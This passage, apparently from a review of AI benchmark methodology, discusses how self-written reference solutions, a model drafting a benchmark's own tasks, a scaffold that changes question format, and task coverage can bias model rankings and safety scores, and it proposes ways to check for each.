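FinTrace's ranking may favor the models that helped write its reference solutions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the candidate solutions, which experts then reviewed, and the same three models ranked first, third and fourth. Four of the nine measures compare a model's work with the reference solution, so at least three of these remain when any one measure is left out. The three models may be the best, but none of the reweightings Cao and colleagues tried could show whether writing the reference solutions helped them. Having people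 write some of the solutions from scratch would be a better check.

Wang and Deng (2026) ranked seven models on DashArena, a benchmark for building data dashboards, and found that the ranking was stable under three ways of combining the comparisons. But one of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, had also drafted the tasks and labelled the examples used to train the judge.

A result can also hold in every analysis and still not mean what it seems to. The map-reduce scaffold lowered safety scores in all 18 of Gringras's main analyses. Gringras then read what the scaffold passed on and found that it usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In a separate experiment, asking the same questions with or without options changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, so some of the apparent loss of safety probably came from the change in question format. More analyses of the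 same scores would not have revealed this.

Recalculating a result from the same tasks cannot show how models would perform on a kind of task that nobody included. For example, the re-analyses of METR's time horizons used only its existing tasks, so they could not show how well models design new AI evaluations. Asking outsiders what the test leaves out, or comparing its tasks with records of real work, can uncover some omissions.
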